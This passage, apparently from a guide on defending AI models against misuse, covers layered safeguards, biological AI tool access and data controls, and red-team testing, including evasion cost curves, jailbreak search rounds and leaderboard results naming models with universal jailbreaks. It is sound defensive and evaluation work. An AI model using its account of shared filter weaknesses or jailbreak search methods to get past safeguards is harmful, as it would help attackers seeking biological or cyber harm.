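Monitoring an account over days or weeks can catch someone who collects a dangerous answer in harmless-looking pieces, and sudden changes in use can reveal a stolen key. The Forum says abuse is hard to define without invading privacy or flagging legitimate research.

Blocking can also interfere with monitoring. The Forum points out that outright refusals may push malicious users to vary their methods, which makes them harder to detect. One proposal is to secretly slow or degrade a suspected user's answers. But sophisticated users may notice, and a wrongly suspected researcher might act on a bad answer. For anything that affects safety or health, an open refusal seems better.

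### Barriers outside the model

Someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever model the customer used, if any, and still works after a model's weights are released. The Forum considers such barriers especially important as more developers become able to build capable models without safeguards.

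Screening misses sequences that aren't in the databases. In July 2025 the law did not require screening, according to the Forum, and some suppliers didn't do it. Identity checks by suppliers also add cost and delay for legitimate laboratories. AI developers don't control the screening or the identity checks, but they can warn suppliers about the misuse they see and help improve the screening.

A cyber attack has no comparable supplier. The nearest equivalent is the target's own security, which includes repairing known flaws, limiting what a stolen password can open and keeping backups. Defenders need to know what to repair, which is one reason Anthropic allows Fable 5 to find flaws that other widely available models could also find.

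### Building the coverage table

The hypothetical developer now uses a table to rate each control point against each route. "Strong" means the developer expects the control to stop most attempts, and "weak" means it expects the control to slow or catch some. The table leaves out data filtering, which the developer doesn't use, and the targets' own security, which would be the same in every row.

| Route | Refusal training | Weight security | Identity checks | Filters | Tool and tuning limits | Monitoring and bans |
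|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised request, chat app | Weak | – | – | Strong | – | Weak |
| Work divided among conversations, chat app | Weak | – | – | Weak | – | Strong |
| Work divided among conversations, cloud partner | Weak | – | – | Weak | – | – |
| Stolen business key, API | Weak | – | – | Strong | – | Weak |
| Customer retrains the model | – | – | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Harmful action through a connected tool | Weak | – | – | Weak | Strong | Weak |
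| Imitation | – | – | Weak | – | – | Weak |
| Stolen weights | – | Strong | – | – | – | – |
| Employee uses the unfiltered staff copy | – | – | – | – | – | – |

An empty row is the most urgent finding. Nothing stops an employee from misusing the unfiltered copy, because the developer designed all its controls for customers. The developer could reduce the number of people with access, require a colleague's approval for each use, and have another team keep the logs.

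The row for stolen weights lists only one control, so nothing else stops an attacker if it fails. The two rows for divided work differ only in the last column, where the developer loses its one strong control because nobody reads the partner's log. Having someone read that log would do more to block this route than improving the filters again, because the filters check each exchange separately.

The developer can find some single points of failure only by reading down the table's columns. Filters are the only strong control for three routes. If all three routes depend on the same filters, one flaw weakens the protection against all of them, even though each row seems to show other protection.

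The columns also show how many routes each early control would affect. Better refusal training would help on five. Data filtering would add at least a weak entry to all nine, including the empty row, which is a reason to reconsider it. But counting entries can mislead because, as the attack tree showed, a control adds most on the route an attacker would actually take. One strong entry on that route may be more useful than nine weak ones.

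The entries are only expectations. The output filter in Anthropic's prototype would have been rated "strong" even while the system was sending text that the filter had flagged. The developer should replace each entry with a dated test result as soon as it has one.

### Do layers multiply?

Suppose an attempt has to get past three layers of controls, each of which misses 10% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attempts get past all three.

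Now suppose that 5% of attempts use a weakness common to all three layers. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attempts. If *m* is each layer's miss rate and *s* is the share of attempts that use the common weakness, then:

combined miss rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × ((*m* − *s*) / (1 − *s*))³

With *m* = 10% and *s* = 5%, the result is just over 5%, so about 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed instead of one. Testing each layer alone would give the same 10% in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from those tests which case applies.

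A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the combined rate at about 5%. A much worse control that missed half of all attempts but failed independently of the other layers would cut it to 2.5%. The developer may therefore do better to add a mediocre control of a different kind than another excellent filter.

Controls can easily share a weakness. If a company trains its input and output filters from one constitution, both may miss a danger that nobody wrote into it. One staff login may be able to switch off several controls, or one exemption for an important customer may apply to all of them.

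Attackers can also defeat independent layers one at a time if the system reports exactly which control blocked each request. A lock with three dials of ten settings each has 1,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right setting, a thief needs at most 30 tries. The developer can tell honest users that it blocked their request, and how to appeal, without naming the control.

The Forum aims for layers with "uncorrelated failure modes". One way to get closer to this is to base the layers on different information. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe reads the model's internal activity and the separate classifier reads the text. They appear to catch different things, and combining them can give stronger protection than either alone. An identity check doesn't depend on the wording of a request.

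Designers can also choose safeguards with different known weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues' models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information from a supplied document. Circuit breaking weakened that ability but wore off with retraining. Using both gave the best results across the attacks, although no combination withstood all of them. It also helps to have different teams control the filters and the account system, so that one bribed employee can't disable both. A DNA supplier is even more independent because it doesn't use the developer's software or staff.

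The developer can check whether the layers fail independently by recording which attempts each one misses. Suppose the filters miss 100 of 1,000 test attempts and account monitoring also misses 100. If they fail independently, about ten attempts should get past both. If 60 do, the developer should use 6% in its estimate instead of 1%, and look for what those 60 have in common. The test attempts should come from skilled attackers, because they are the most likely to look for a weakness the layers share.

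## How is the analysis used when a project is only an idea?

The hypothetical developer already has a design for its model and four channels to sell it through. Much of the same analysis works earlier, when a project is only a grant application and there is nothing to test. It is especially useful for biological AI tools. These are models trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, to make predictions about living things or design new parts for them. University groups build many of these tools. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024) write in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, a report for the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), that sharing code openly is a very strong norm in parts of the field. Developers may therefore have released a tool publicly before anyone tests it for misuse.

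When a project is only an idea, a reviewer can judge what the tool should be able to do, how someone might misuse that ability, which data the team will use, who the users will be and how the team will release the tool. Most proposals already contain much of this information. Nobody can measure how hard it is to get around the model's safeguards until the model exists.

The data a project plans to use are often the most informative part of the proposal. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog summary of a National Academies report, describes biological data as the leading indicator of emerging AI capabilities. It adds that high-quality datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures. A team that reuses public data is therefore less likely to create a new danger than one that fills a gap with its own experiments.

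*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), also written for NTI, lists three risk factors: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and the ability to work across many kinds of organism. A team can check its plans for all three before training anything.

### Choices that are hard to undo

People have the most control over a technology early on, when they know the least about it. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026), in *The time window before biological AI spreads*, apply this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, to biological AI. One way to handle it is to focus an early review on the few choices that nobody can reverse, and leave the rest until there is evidence.

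| Choice | Changing it in the proposal | Changing it later |
|---|---|---|
| Which hazardous measurements to collect | Choosing a safer experiment | Secure storage for as long as the data exist; no recall once they are public |
| What to train on | Editing a list | Training the model again |
| Whether to publish the weights | Editing a sentence | No way to retrieve the copies |
| Who pays to host the tool | Adding a line to the budget | Finding money after the grant ends |
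| What to promise funders and journals | A conversation | A broken promise or a delayed paper |

Copies of a released model can spread widely. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the February 2025 release of the weights, code and training data for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. About a year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reported more than 100,000 downloads from one site and more than 48,000 downloads of the training data.

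Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that hazardous data, once released, are as hard to recall as model weights. The data may also be useful to every later model, including those built by people the original team doesn't know. Keeping the weights private achieves less if the code and training data are public, because anyone with the skill and enough computing power can then rebuild the model.

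A team can move from closed to open, though. Google DeepMind first offered AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins, through a free website for non-commercial researchers. After a backlash, it agreed to release the weights and the code for running the model, and academic users can now download the weights.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that tests during the delay reveal a danger, *H* is the harm that keeping the weights private would then prevent, and *D* is the benefit lost by waiting. If *p* is 5%, the harm must be more than 20 times the lost benefit. If a hosted version gives users 90% of the benefit in the meantime, only 10% is lost, so the harm need only be more than twice the full benefit. But if nobody runs tests, *p* is close to zero and the delay achieves almost nothing. Trump and colleagues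 similarly argue that a pause matters only if people can use it to fix problems.

### A procedure for early review

A small team can do a first review in an afternoon, preferably with someone from outside the project.

1. Name the worst plausible uses. One sentence on each harm is enough. The team shouldn't work out how to cause it, since a detailed list of dangerous designs could help someone.
2. Sketch the threat actors and their routes. A novice, a trained biologist with a laboratory and a departing member of the team make a reasonable start. A full attack tree can wait until someone can estimate the hours.
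3. Assume that each planned safeguard fails, one at a time. Then do the same for any group of safeguards that one mistake could disable.
4. Ask what remains. Would anyone notice the misuse? Could the team still stop it? Would the person still need materials that a supplier might refuse to sell?
5. Decide. If the remaining risk is small, the team proceeds. If a change to the design would remove the worst use without spoiling the project, it makes the change. If the project needs the dangerous ability, it restricts access, and if no form of access leaves an acceptable risk, it stops.
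6. Record the assumptions and the events that will trigger another review.

When a project is only an idea, the team has no test results from which to estimate how well a safeguard works. It can still assume that a safeguard fails and check whether another one would stop the attacker. Any project looks reckless if reviewers assume that every safeguard fails at once against an attacker of unlimited skill, so they should assume that several fail together only when they can name a common cause.

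The events in the last step should be specific enough that nobody has to argue about whether they have happened. "The model becomes more capable" is too vague. Better examples are "we add data from a new kind of organism", "a laboratory test shows that the designs work" and "somebody asks for the weights". Trump and colleagues, writing about restrictions on finished models, want each restriction to name the tested ability that justifies it and the evidence that would end it. These details matter even more for early restrictions, because they begin with less evidence.

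### What Evo 2's developers left out

Evo 2's developers made a safety decision before training by leaving out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals, plants and fungi. (The 2025 announcement refers more broadly to "pathogens". A review should record exactly what the team left out, or later readers may assume more protection than there is.)

Many of the experts Carter and colleagues consulted in 2024 had doubted that leaving data out of training would work. Biological models are meant to handle tasks they haven't seen, so a model might fill in what was missing. Developers of another protein model had removed broad groups of protein shapes from its training data, and this had a limited effect on how well it handled those shapes.

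The exclusion in Evo 2 had a clearer effect. Arc Institute reports that it weakened the model's predictions about human viruses, and that when red teams tried to get the model to produce proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random". The developers ran these tests themselves, on the model as released.

Researchers later gave Evo 2 further training on the kind of data its developers had left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include some of those researchers, reports that the model then made better predictions about viruses that infect people. It is unclear how much of the lost ability returned, because nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026)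 found that retraining could almost entirely undo a similar exclusion in protein models.

Developers could have found this problem on paper by using the procedure above. If they host the model, they can refuse to retrain it on the missing data, but once the weights are public, they can't stop others from doing so. They should therefore decide on the data and the form of release together.

### Managed access to biological tools

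Carter and colleagues describe guardrails for every stage of a tool's development, from conception to release. The earliest guardrails control access to training data and computing. Later ones cover the choice of data, training methods, built-in screening and evaluation, and the last controls who gets the model. The researchers expected this last control to be necessary because users could remove many of the others from a fully open model.

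Carter and Butchello turned this into a framework for *managed access*, in which the checks on users depend on the tool's risk and on how much of it they receive:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many kinds of protein or DNA, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
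| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy, and is unlikely to work for others | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Learns from high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory results on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason |

From level 2 upwards, hosting a tool reduces the checks on users by one step, because the host can watch for unusual use and keep the safeguards in place.

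To confirm that someone is identifiable and legitimate, a developer might check an email address and a link to a relevant institution or group. Establishing that the person has a good reason takes more work. The developer might hold a video call or check an identity document, and look for evidence of scientific activity. For a specific project, the developer might also read the grant documents and contact one of the person's colleagues who knows about the plans.

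Many small laboratories can't do all this. The organisations that Carter and Butchello interviewed mentioned hosting bills, legal fees and staff time. Academic groups also tend to lose their funding once a tool is finished, which gives them a practical reason to publish it and let others maintain it. Carter and Butchello therefore propose that funders pay for hosting and help produce standard licences, that developers consider the risk level while designing the tool, and that shared platforms check users consistently and keep tools running.

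The checks can also exclude people who should have access. Measures of legitimacy tend to favour well-known institutions over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Some interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge applications. Another pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves in case their research makes them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

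### Controls on the most hazardous data

Managed access to a model gives little protection if the data it was trained on are freely available to train another one. More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on certain biological data, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels*. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Higher levels cover increasingly sensitive data about viruses, up to measurements of changes that could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous.

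At the lower restricted levels, researchers would register or prove their identity, and the provider would log their access. At levels 3 and 4, they would work in a *trusted research environment*, where they bring their programs to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Restricted data can still be easy for researchers to find and reuse. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that data can meet the usual principles of open science even with access controls.

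The proposal applies only to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that are already public. Scientists would use a simple tool to classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as recipients of public money. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen during a serious outbreak, and would have to do so quickly because that is when open data can do the most good.

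Bloomfield and colleagues base the levels on their expectation that laboratory measurements of what viruses do will contribute more to dangerous abilities than genetic sequences alone, but this may prove wrong. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences how well viruses will do, and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

### A university team plans a protein model

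Suppose a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and two students are applying for a three-year grant. They want to build a model that designs enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions) to break down plastic waste. They plan to train it on public protein data. A collaborator has also offered unpublished measurements of proteins from viruses that infect people, which might improve the model and interest vaccine researchers.

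The worst plausible uses the team can think of are designing a harmful protein and altering part of a virus. A novice would struggle to make either one, so the team worries more about a trained biologist or a student who leaves with a copy of everything. As safeguards, they plan to screen each design against known dangerous proteins and to control the weights.

The team first decides to leave out the collaborator's data. The measurements would add little to a project about plastic, and could move the tool to level 3 or 4. If the safeguards then failed, somebody would have a more dangerous tool than the project needed. Leaving the data out is a loss for vaccine researchers, but they could propose a separate project with suitable checks.

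Without those data, the model resembles NTI's example for level 2. The team does plan to test its designs in a laboratory, which Carter and Butchello say may justify a higher level if the designs are very unlike natural proteins. It settles on level 2, records its reasons and compares three ways to release the model, using rough estimates:

| | Open weights | Hosted tool | Download for vetted users |
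|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Anyone with the skill and computing | Anyone with a web browser | Approved people with the skill and computing |
| Cost over three years | Almost nothing | $54,000 for computing | 225 hours of checks |
| If the screen fails | The team can only warn people | The team can repair it, suspend users or close the tool | The team can stop approving users |
| If someone shares the weights | They are already public | A thief has to get them first | The result is the same as open weights |

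The 225 hours allow 15 minutes for each of 300 applicants a year. At level 3, each check would take 90 minutes, bringing the total to 1,350 hours, far too much for a team of four.

One careless user can turn vetted downloads into an open release. If the team approves all 900 applicants and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰, or 59%. The team chooses the hosted tool, which at level 2 needs no identity checks, and adds the $54,000 to its grant application.

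Publishing the code would also be risky because the training data are public, so anyone with the code could rebuild the model for perhaps $20,000 in computing. The team decides to show the code to journal reviewers in confidence and publish a detailed written description instead. A few of the people Carter and colleagues interviewed thought such a description could be enough for scientific purposes. A skilled group could still rebuild the model from it. The team accepts that risk for a level 2 tool, but for a level 4 tool it would have to protect the data too.

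The team will review the decision if the designs work well on proteins unrelated to plastic, if anyone proposes adding viral data, or if a user asks to retrain the model. It will also do so six months before the hosting money runs out, because otherwise it might publish the weights based on a lack of money rather than a judgement about risk.

### Does early restriction burden useful science?

An early review may restrict work because of harm that nobody has demonstrated. In 2024, Carter and colleagues found that it was unclear how people could misuse biological tools and how easily they could turn a design into something real. The burden of review on scientists is less speculative. Bloomfield and colleagues report that committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months, and that scientists find some of their decisions arbitrary.

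Openness also leads to work that the developer wouldn't have planned. Other researchers have used Evo 2 to study Alzheimer's disease and farm animals, and one group distilled it into a version that needs 500 times less time and memory for some tasks. A hosted tool might not have allowed the distillation.

Supporters of early review reply that restrictions should be proportionate to the risk. Under both 2026 proposals, work at the lowest level has no restrictions, and the strictest checks apply to a small part of the field. A hosted tool can even widen access, because users don't need their own computing resources or much technical skill.

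This is a good answer to fears of blanket controls, but it depends on putting projects at the right level, which is hardest when the project is only an idea. Cautious reviewers may choose too high a level because nobody will blame them for a discovery that never happened. Deadlines, appeals and written conditions for lifting a restriction give some protection against this. So does using reviewers who gain nothing from a restriction, since Trump and colleagues warn that a pause can become a way to keep out competitors. For choices the team can reverse, the objection to controls is usually strong enough that the team should proceed and monitor the results. The objection is much weaker for hazardous data and the weights of a high-risk model, because copies will already be out by the time harm is proven.

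### Do early reviews change projects?

The most direct evidence comes from Stanford University, where a panel reviewed AI research proposals for harm to society. *ESR* (Bernstein, 2021) describes the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers who had dealt with the panel felt that it had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to submit future projects.

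These are researchers' own impressions, with no comparison group, and people may describe a panel generously if they expect to meet it again. Misuse was only one of the panel's common concerns, along with harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. The result is fair evidence that early review can change plans, but it doesn't show that the changes made misuse harder.

The European Union has run early reviews on a much larger scale, for research of all kinds. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* explains that applicants to this EU funding programme listed the ethical issues in their own proposals, and that outside experts then screened many of those proposals. According to *Ethics appraisal procedure in 79,670 Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals*, almost as many individual fellowships were cleared with conditions as without. It is harder to tell whether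 the conditions changed the research. In 2014, the experts marked only 21 of 1,305 such proposals for a check during the project.

AI conferences usually review ethics after the work is done, and *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that their reviewers gain influence "very late in most research projects". It also explains that the effects of review are hard to measure because comparing two versions of a paper shows what its authors changed but not why. The researchers therefore read the full review histories of 25 cases and interviewed authors. Funders could make the effects of early reviews easier to measure by keeping each plan from before and after the review, with the team's reason for every change.

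## How are safeguards tested before release?

The hypothetical developer's coverage table rates each control against each route, but these ratings are still only expectations. Once the model exists, people can attack the safeguards and measure how long they last. Before testing starts, the developer has to decide who will test which routes and what result will count as a pass.

### From the map to a test plan

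Each important route on the map needs its own test. Part of the developer's plan might look like this, with invented limits:

| Route | Tester and starting access | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised request, chat app | Red team with ordinary verified accounts | No member gets useful answers to more than two of 20 tasks within 300 hours |
| Work divided among conversations, cloud partner | Red team with accounts opened through the partner | The same, with every account's history open to the partner's reviewers |
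| Banned person returns | Fraud specialists whose accounts the developer has just banned | Getting a new account takes at least five hours |
| Stolen business key | A tester holding the key of a customer who has agreed to the test | Someone notices the unusual use and cancels the key within a day |
| Customer retrains the model | Machine-learning specialists with a business account | The chat app's limit, applied to the retrained model |
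| Employee uses the unfiltered staff copy | An employee with typical permissions | No use without a colleague's approval, and an alert for every attempt |

A tester's starting access matters as much as their skill. Even the best red-teamer can't learn anything about the fine-tuning service from an ordinary chat account. Thieves are already known to steal keys from customers, so the developer should give a tester a key to find out what a thief could do with one.

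Few developers can test everything thoroughly, so the attack tree helps them decide what to test first. Two routes in the tree depend on the developer's guess that getting past the refusals and filters takes 60 hours, so measuring that step first would correct the estimates for both. The developer should also send a large sample of harmless requests through the same system to count false alarms.

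### Five ways to search for a bypass

| Method | What testers can learn from it | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Whether a new version is worse than the last | Anything that nobody put in the set |
| Automated search | Which of a huge number of combinations work | Weaknesses of a kind the search doesn't cover |
| Expert red team | New kinds of weakness, and how long they take to find | Whatever a small group doesn't think of |
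| Bounty | What many people with different backgrounds can find | The findings of people who won't take part |
| Outside evaluators | What the developer overlooked or played down | Anything their access doesn't let them reach |

A fixed set of test requests is easy to run and gives comparable results, but those results depend on the form of the requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested models on subjects such as privacy, illegal activity and hate, first with direct requests and then with jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale gave harmful answers to 11.67% of the direct requests and 45.33% of the requests that used jailbreaks. Most of the other models did well on direct requests, so a developer that tested only those would have learned little about how the models compare against jailbreaks.

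Fixed sets of attacks also become outdated. Companies quickly patch the exact versions that circulate widely, so a model might pass a test made of last year's jailbreaks but fail against similar ones. For this reason, FAR.AI rewrites published attacks before using them.

Automated search and human testers complement each other. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) describes how OpenAI used both on GPT-5.6. The automated search looked for universal jailbreaks, covering more patterns than people could try by hand and finding failures earlier. Outside experts then tried creative attacks that an automated system might miss.

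Neither is much use for the other rows of the test plan. For example, testers can't find out whether anyone reads the cloud partner's log by running a program that sends a million prompts. They have to behave suspiciously on a partner account and wait to see whether anyone reacts.

### The evasion cost curve

Clymer and colleagues describe how a red team could measure the effort needed to get around an assistant's safeguards. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps in a serious attempt. Each red-team member tries to get answers to as many of these requests as possible, in any order and with any wording. They may use whatever a real novice could, including the internet, other AI models and a cash budget.

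After submitting an answer, a member sees the grader's helpfulness score and can try again, with a limit on how often. This feedback makes the test harder on the safeguards than real life, where a novice may not know whether an answer is right. Clymer and colleagues also consider a more realistic version that penalises wrong submissions, since a novice who acted on bad information would lose time. A harsher version gives members the correct answer in advance, so they can tell immediately when the model is wrong.

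Each member's results form an evasion cost curve. Suppose three people test the hypothetical developer's chat app:

| Member | First useful answer | Second | Third | All 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 hours | 150 hours | 240 hours | Not reached |
| B | 130 hours | 290 hours | 410 hours | Not reached |
| C | 305 hours | 305 hours | 306 hours | 309 hours |

A's curve climbs slowly because every answer takes new work. C's curve is flat for 305 hours and then almost vertical, which suggests that C found a universal jailbreak. The pass criterion allows at most two useful answers within 300 hours, so on these figures the safeguards fail against A and pass against C.

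C's result is arguably worse, because other people could reuse the method in minutes. If the developer had stopped the test at the 300-hour limit, it would have recorded that C got nothing. The developer should therefore let promising work continue past the limit, and consider both how results change with time spent and how easily someone else could reuse the method.

A single curve also gives little information about how much people vary. Clymer and colleagues combine the curves and extrapolate from them to a general relationship between time spent and requests fulfilled. With curves from only three members, that extrapolation would be mostly guesswork.

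### Adding the time lost to bans

In this test, Clymer and colleagues have the developer tell members when it would have banned them and add time to their score, rather than banning them. With real bans, members would spend much of their time waiting for new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks, and the results would depend heavily on who happened to get caught. Members still have a reason to avoid suspicion, because they earn more for succeeding quickly.

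A separate red team finds out how much time each ban should add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Red-teamers can't use illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate the effect of those methods. The developer needs to do this assessment only once for each set of identity checks.

Say the developer would have banned A 12 times before the third useful answer, and the other team needs six hours to replace an account:

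time for the third answer = 240 + (12 × 6) = 312 hours

The chat app's figure is above 300, so A's result there becomes a pass. The same model with the same filters fails on the cloud partner's channel, because nobody bans users there and the figure stays at 240.

The chat app passes only narrowly. If replacing an account took less than five hours, A would be back under 300. Someone with a stock of fraudulent accounts could replace one in minutes, so the developer can't use this figure for a criminal group. It also shouldn't use the attack tree's figure of 18 hours for surviving bans, because A would have lost four times as much.

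Rapid repairs to the safeguards cause a similar problem. A red-team member who finds a universal jailbreak could fulfill the whole set of requests before the next daily update, while a novice working on a slow project might use only a few answers a day. In Clymer and colleagues' design, the developer therefore also runs the update whenever a member has fulfilled as many requests as a real user could benefit from in a day. For cyber attacks that number should probably be high, because an attacker already inside a network could use many answers within hours.

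If jailbreaks are rare, the developer may make too few fixes to judge how well they work. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak found and giving them to different red team members. The developer can then see whether a fix for the original jailbreak also stops the variations.

### How long do universal jailbreaks take to find?

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives some times from real tests. In these tests, the Institute's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that gets forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

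| What the Institute compared | Less protected case | Better protected case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different subjects | 10 minutes (not biology) | 5 hours (biology) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed models | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the jailbreak for the older model was already public and worked on 98% of requests. For the newer one, the experts had to develop a new, more complex attack, which worked on 89%. The roughly fortyfold increase in time is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much stronger, at least in biology.

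If the hypothetical developer, whose concern is cyber attacks, tested only one subject, it could miss weaker safeguards in others. One model took five hours to jailbreak for biology but only ten minutes for another subject. The UK AI Security Institute explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, may cover only one kind of request. Subjects with fewer harmless uses may also be easier to protect without annoying honest customers.

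Results for an earlier model don't carry over to a newer one either. The Institute used attacks from a public competition and found almost no correlation between a model's capability and how well it resisted them (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

The developer can't use these hours directly in its requirement because they measure how long experts took, and the Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. If the developer hired people as skilled as the Institute's to test the chat app, a system of that strength would fall far short of 300 hours, but it might pass if the testers had only a novice's skills. The developer therefore has to report the red team's skill alongside the hours.

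### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

The Institute doesn't name the models it compares, but FAR.AI does. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains how FAR.AI tested four models in the same way in July 2026.

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. People can combine them in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 on each model.

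One test used 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical requests that would be dangerous whatever reason the user gave, and two experts reviewed each of these. The rest were less technical but plainly harmful. When asked directly, almost every model refused almost every request in the disputed subjects. This matters because an answer that anyone can get by asking is not evidence of a jailbreak.

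Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI used three rounds, treating each subject separately:

1. Each combination faced eight requests in a subject and had to succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors faced 24 different requests and had to succeed on at least half.
3. Those that remained faced all 72 requests in the subject. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75%.

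| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert raised the success rate from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A random search can therefore greatly understate what a skilled person could do with the same materials.

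FAR.AI found that the expert and the random search did best against the same models in the same subjects, and concluded that expertise helped exploit known weak points more effectively rather than uncover different ones. But the expert had to use the same building blocks as the random search and spread the choices evenly among the main types of attack. This left little room to find a different kind of weakness, so the result reflects the design of the test more than the abilities of experts.

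The study also shows why a developer should test every subject again when it updates a model. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they included at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, so they show how hard a jailbreak is to find and don't predict what one would sell for. The $58 figure for Grok 4.5 is an estimate of the average cost of finding a jailbreak, based on 63 successes. FAR.AI had no successes on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figure of more than $14,000 is the least that a search of this kind would probably cost. If FAR.AI had tried twice as many random combinations and still found nothing, that minimum would have roughly doubled without any change in the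 models.

The minimum of $14,000 is also less than half of the $30,000 that the hypothetical developer's novice can spend. Even if the developer's model had done as well as Fable 5, this test alone couldn't show that a universal jailbreak would cost more than $30,000.

### What does finding nothing prove?

If a share *p* of all possible attacks of some kind would work, the chance that *n* random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

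*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

For 1,000 random attacks, *p* is about 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of FAR.AI's combinations had been universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol, a random sample of 1,000 would have included at least one of them more than 95% of the time. This is what it means to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.3%.

An attacker needs only one universal jailbreak, and there are more than 100 million combinations. If the sample represents them fairly, a rate of 0.3% means that as many as 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks, and FAR.AI could still easily have missed them all.

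Smaller tests give much weaker evidence that a model's safeguards work. About 1.8% of the random combinations worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If FAR.AI had tried only 100 combinations, it would have had about a 16% chance of finding none that worked, the same result as for Fable 5.

By the same calculation, if ten human red-teamers all fail to get around the chat app's safeguards, up to 26% of similar people might still succeed. To bring that below 1%, the developer would need 299 people to try and all 299 to fail. A developer is unlikely to hire 299 skilled testers for 300 hours each, so it has to rely partly on choosing testers who are clearly better than the expected attacker. Whether they are better is a judgement that the statistics can't confirm.

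The calculation applies only to attacks drawn at random from the same pool. It doesn't apply to FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided combinations, because one person chose them, or to kinds of attack outside the pool. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, which it says can be especially effective against the best-protected models but cost much more to run.

FAR.AI's total would also leave out a combination that worked on 70% of cyber requests, even though it would be very useful to an attacker. The hypothetical developer's criterion is far stricter, since three useful answers out of 20, or 15%, are enough to fail.

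Grading errors raise FAR.AI's threshold further in practice. When its staff checked 600 responses by hand, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. If the graders miss that share of every combination's successes, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to be recorded as working on 75%. The misses probably aren't spread so evenly, but FAR.AI acknowledges that there may be more universal jailbreaks than it found. It argues that the errors don't affect the comparison between models.

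A developer can check its graders by mixing in answers that people have already judged. If a test finds no harmful answers, the developer should also report how many of the known harmful answers the grader missed, because a grader that never flagged a harmful answer would give every system a perfect score.

### Two test results for GPT-5.6 Sol

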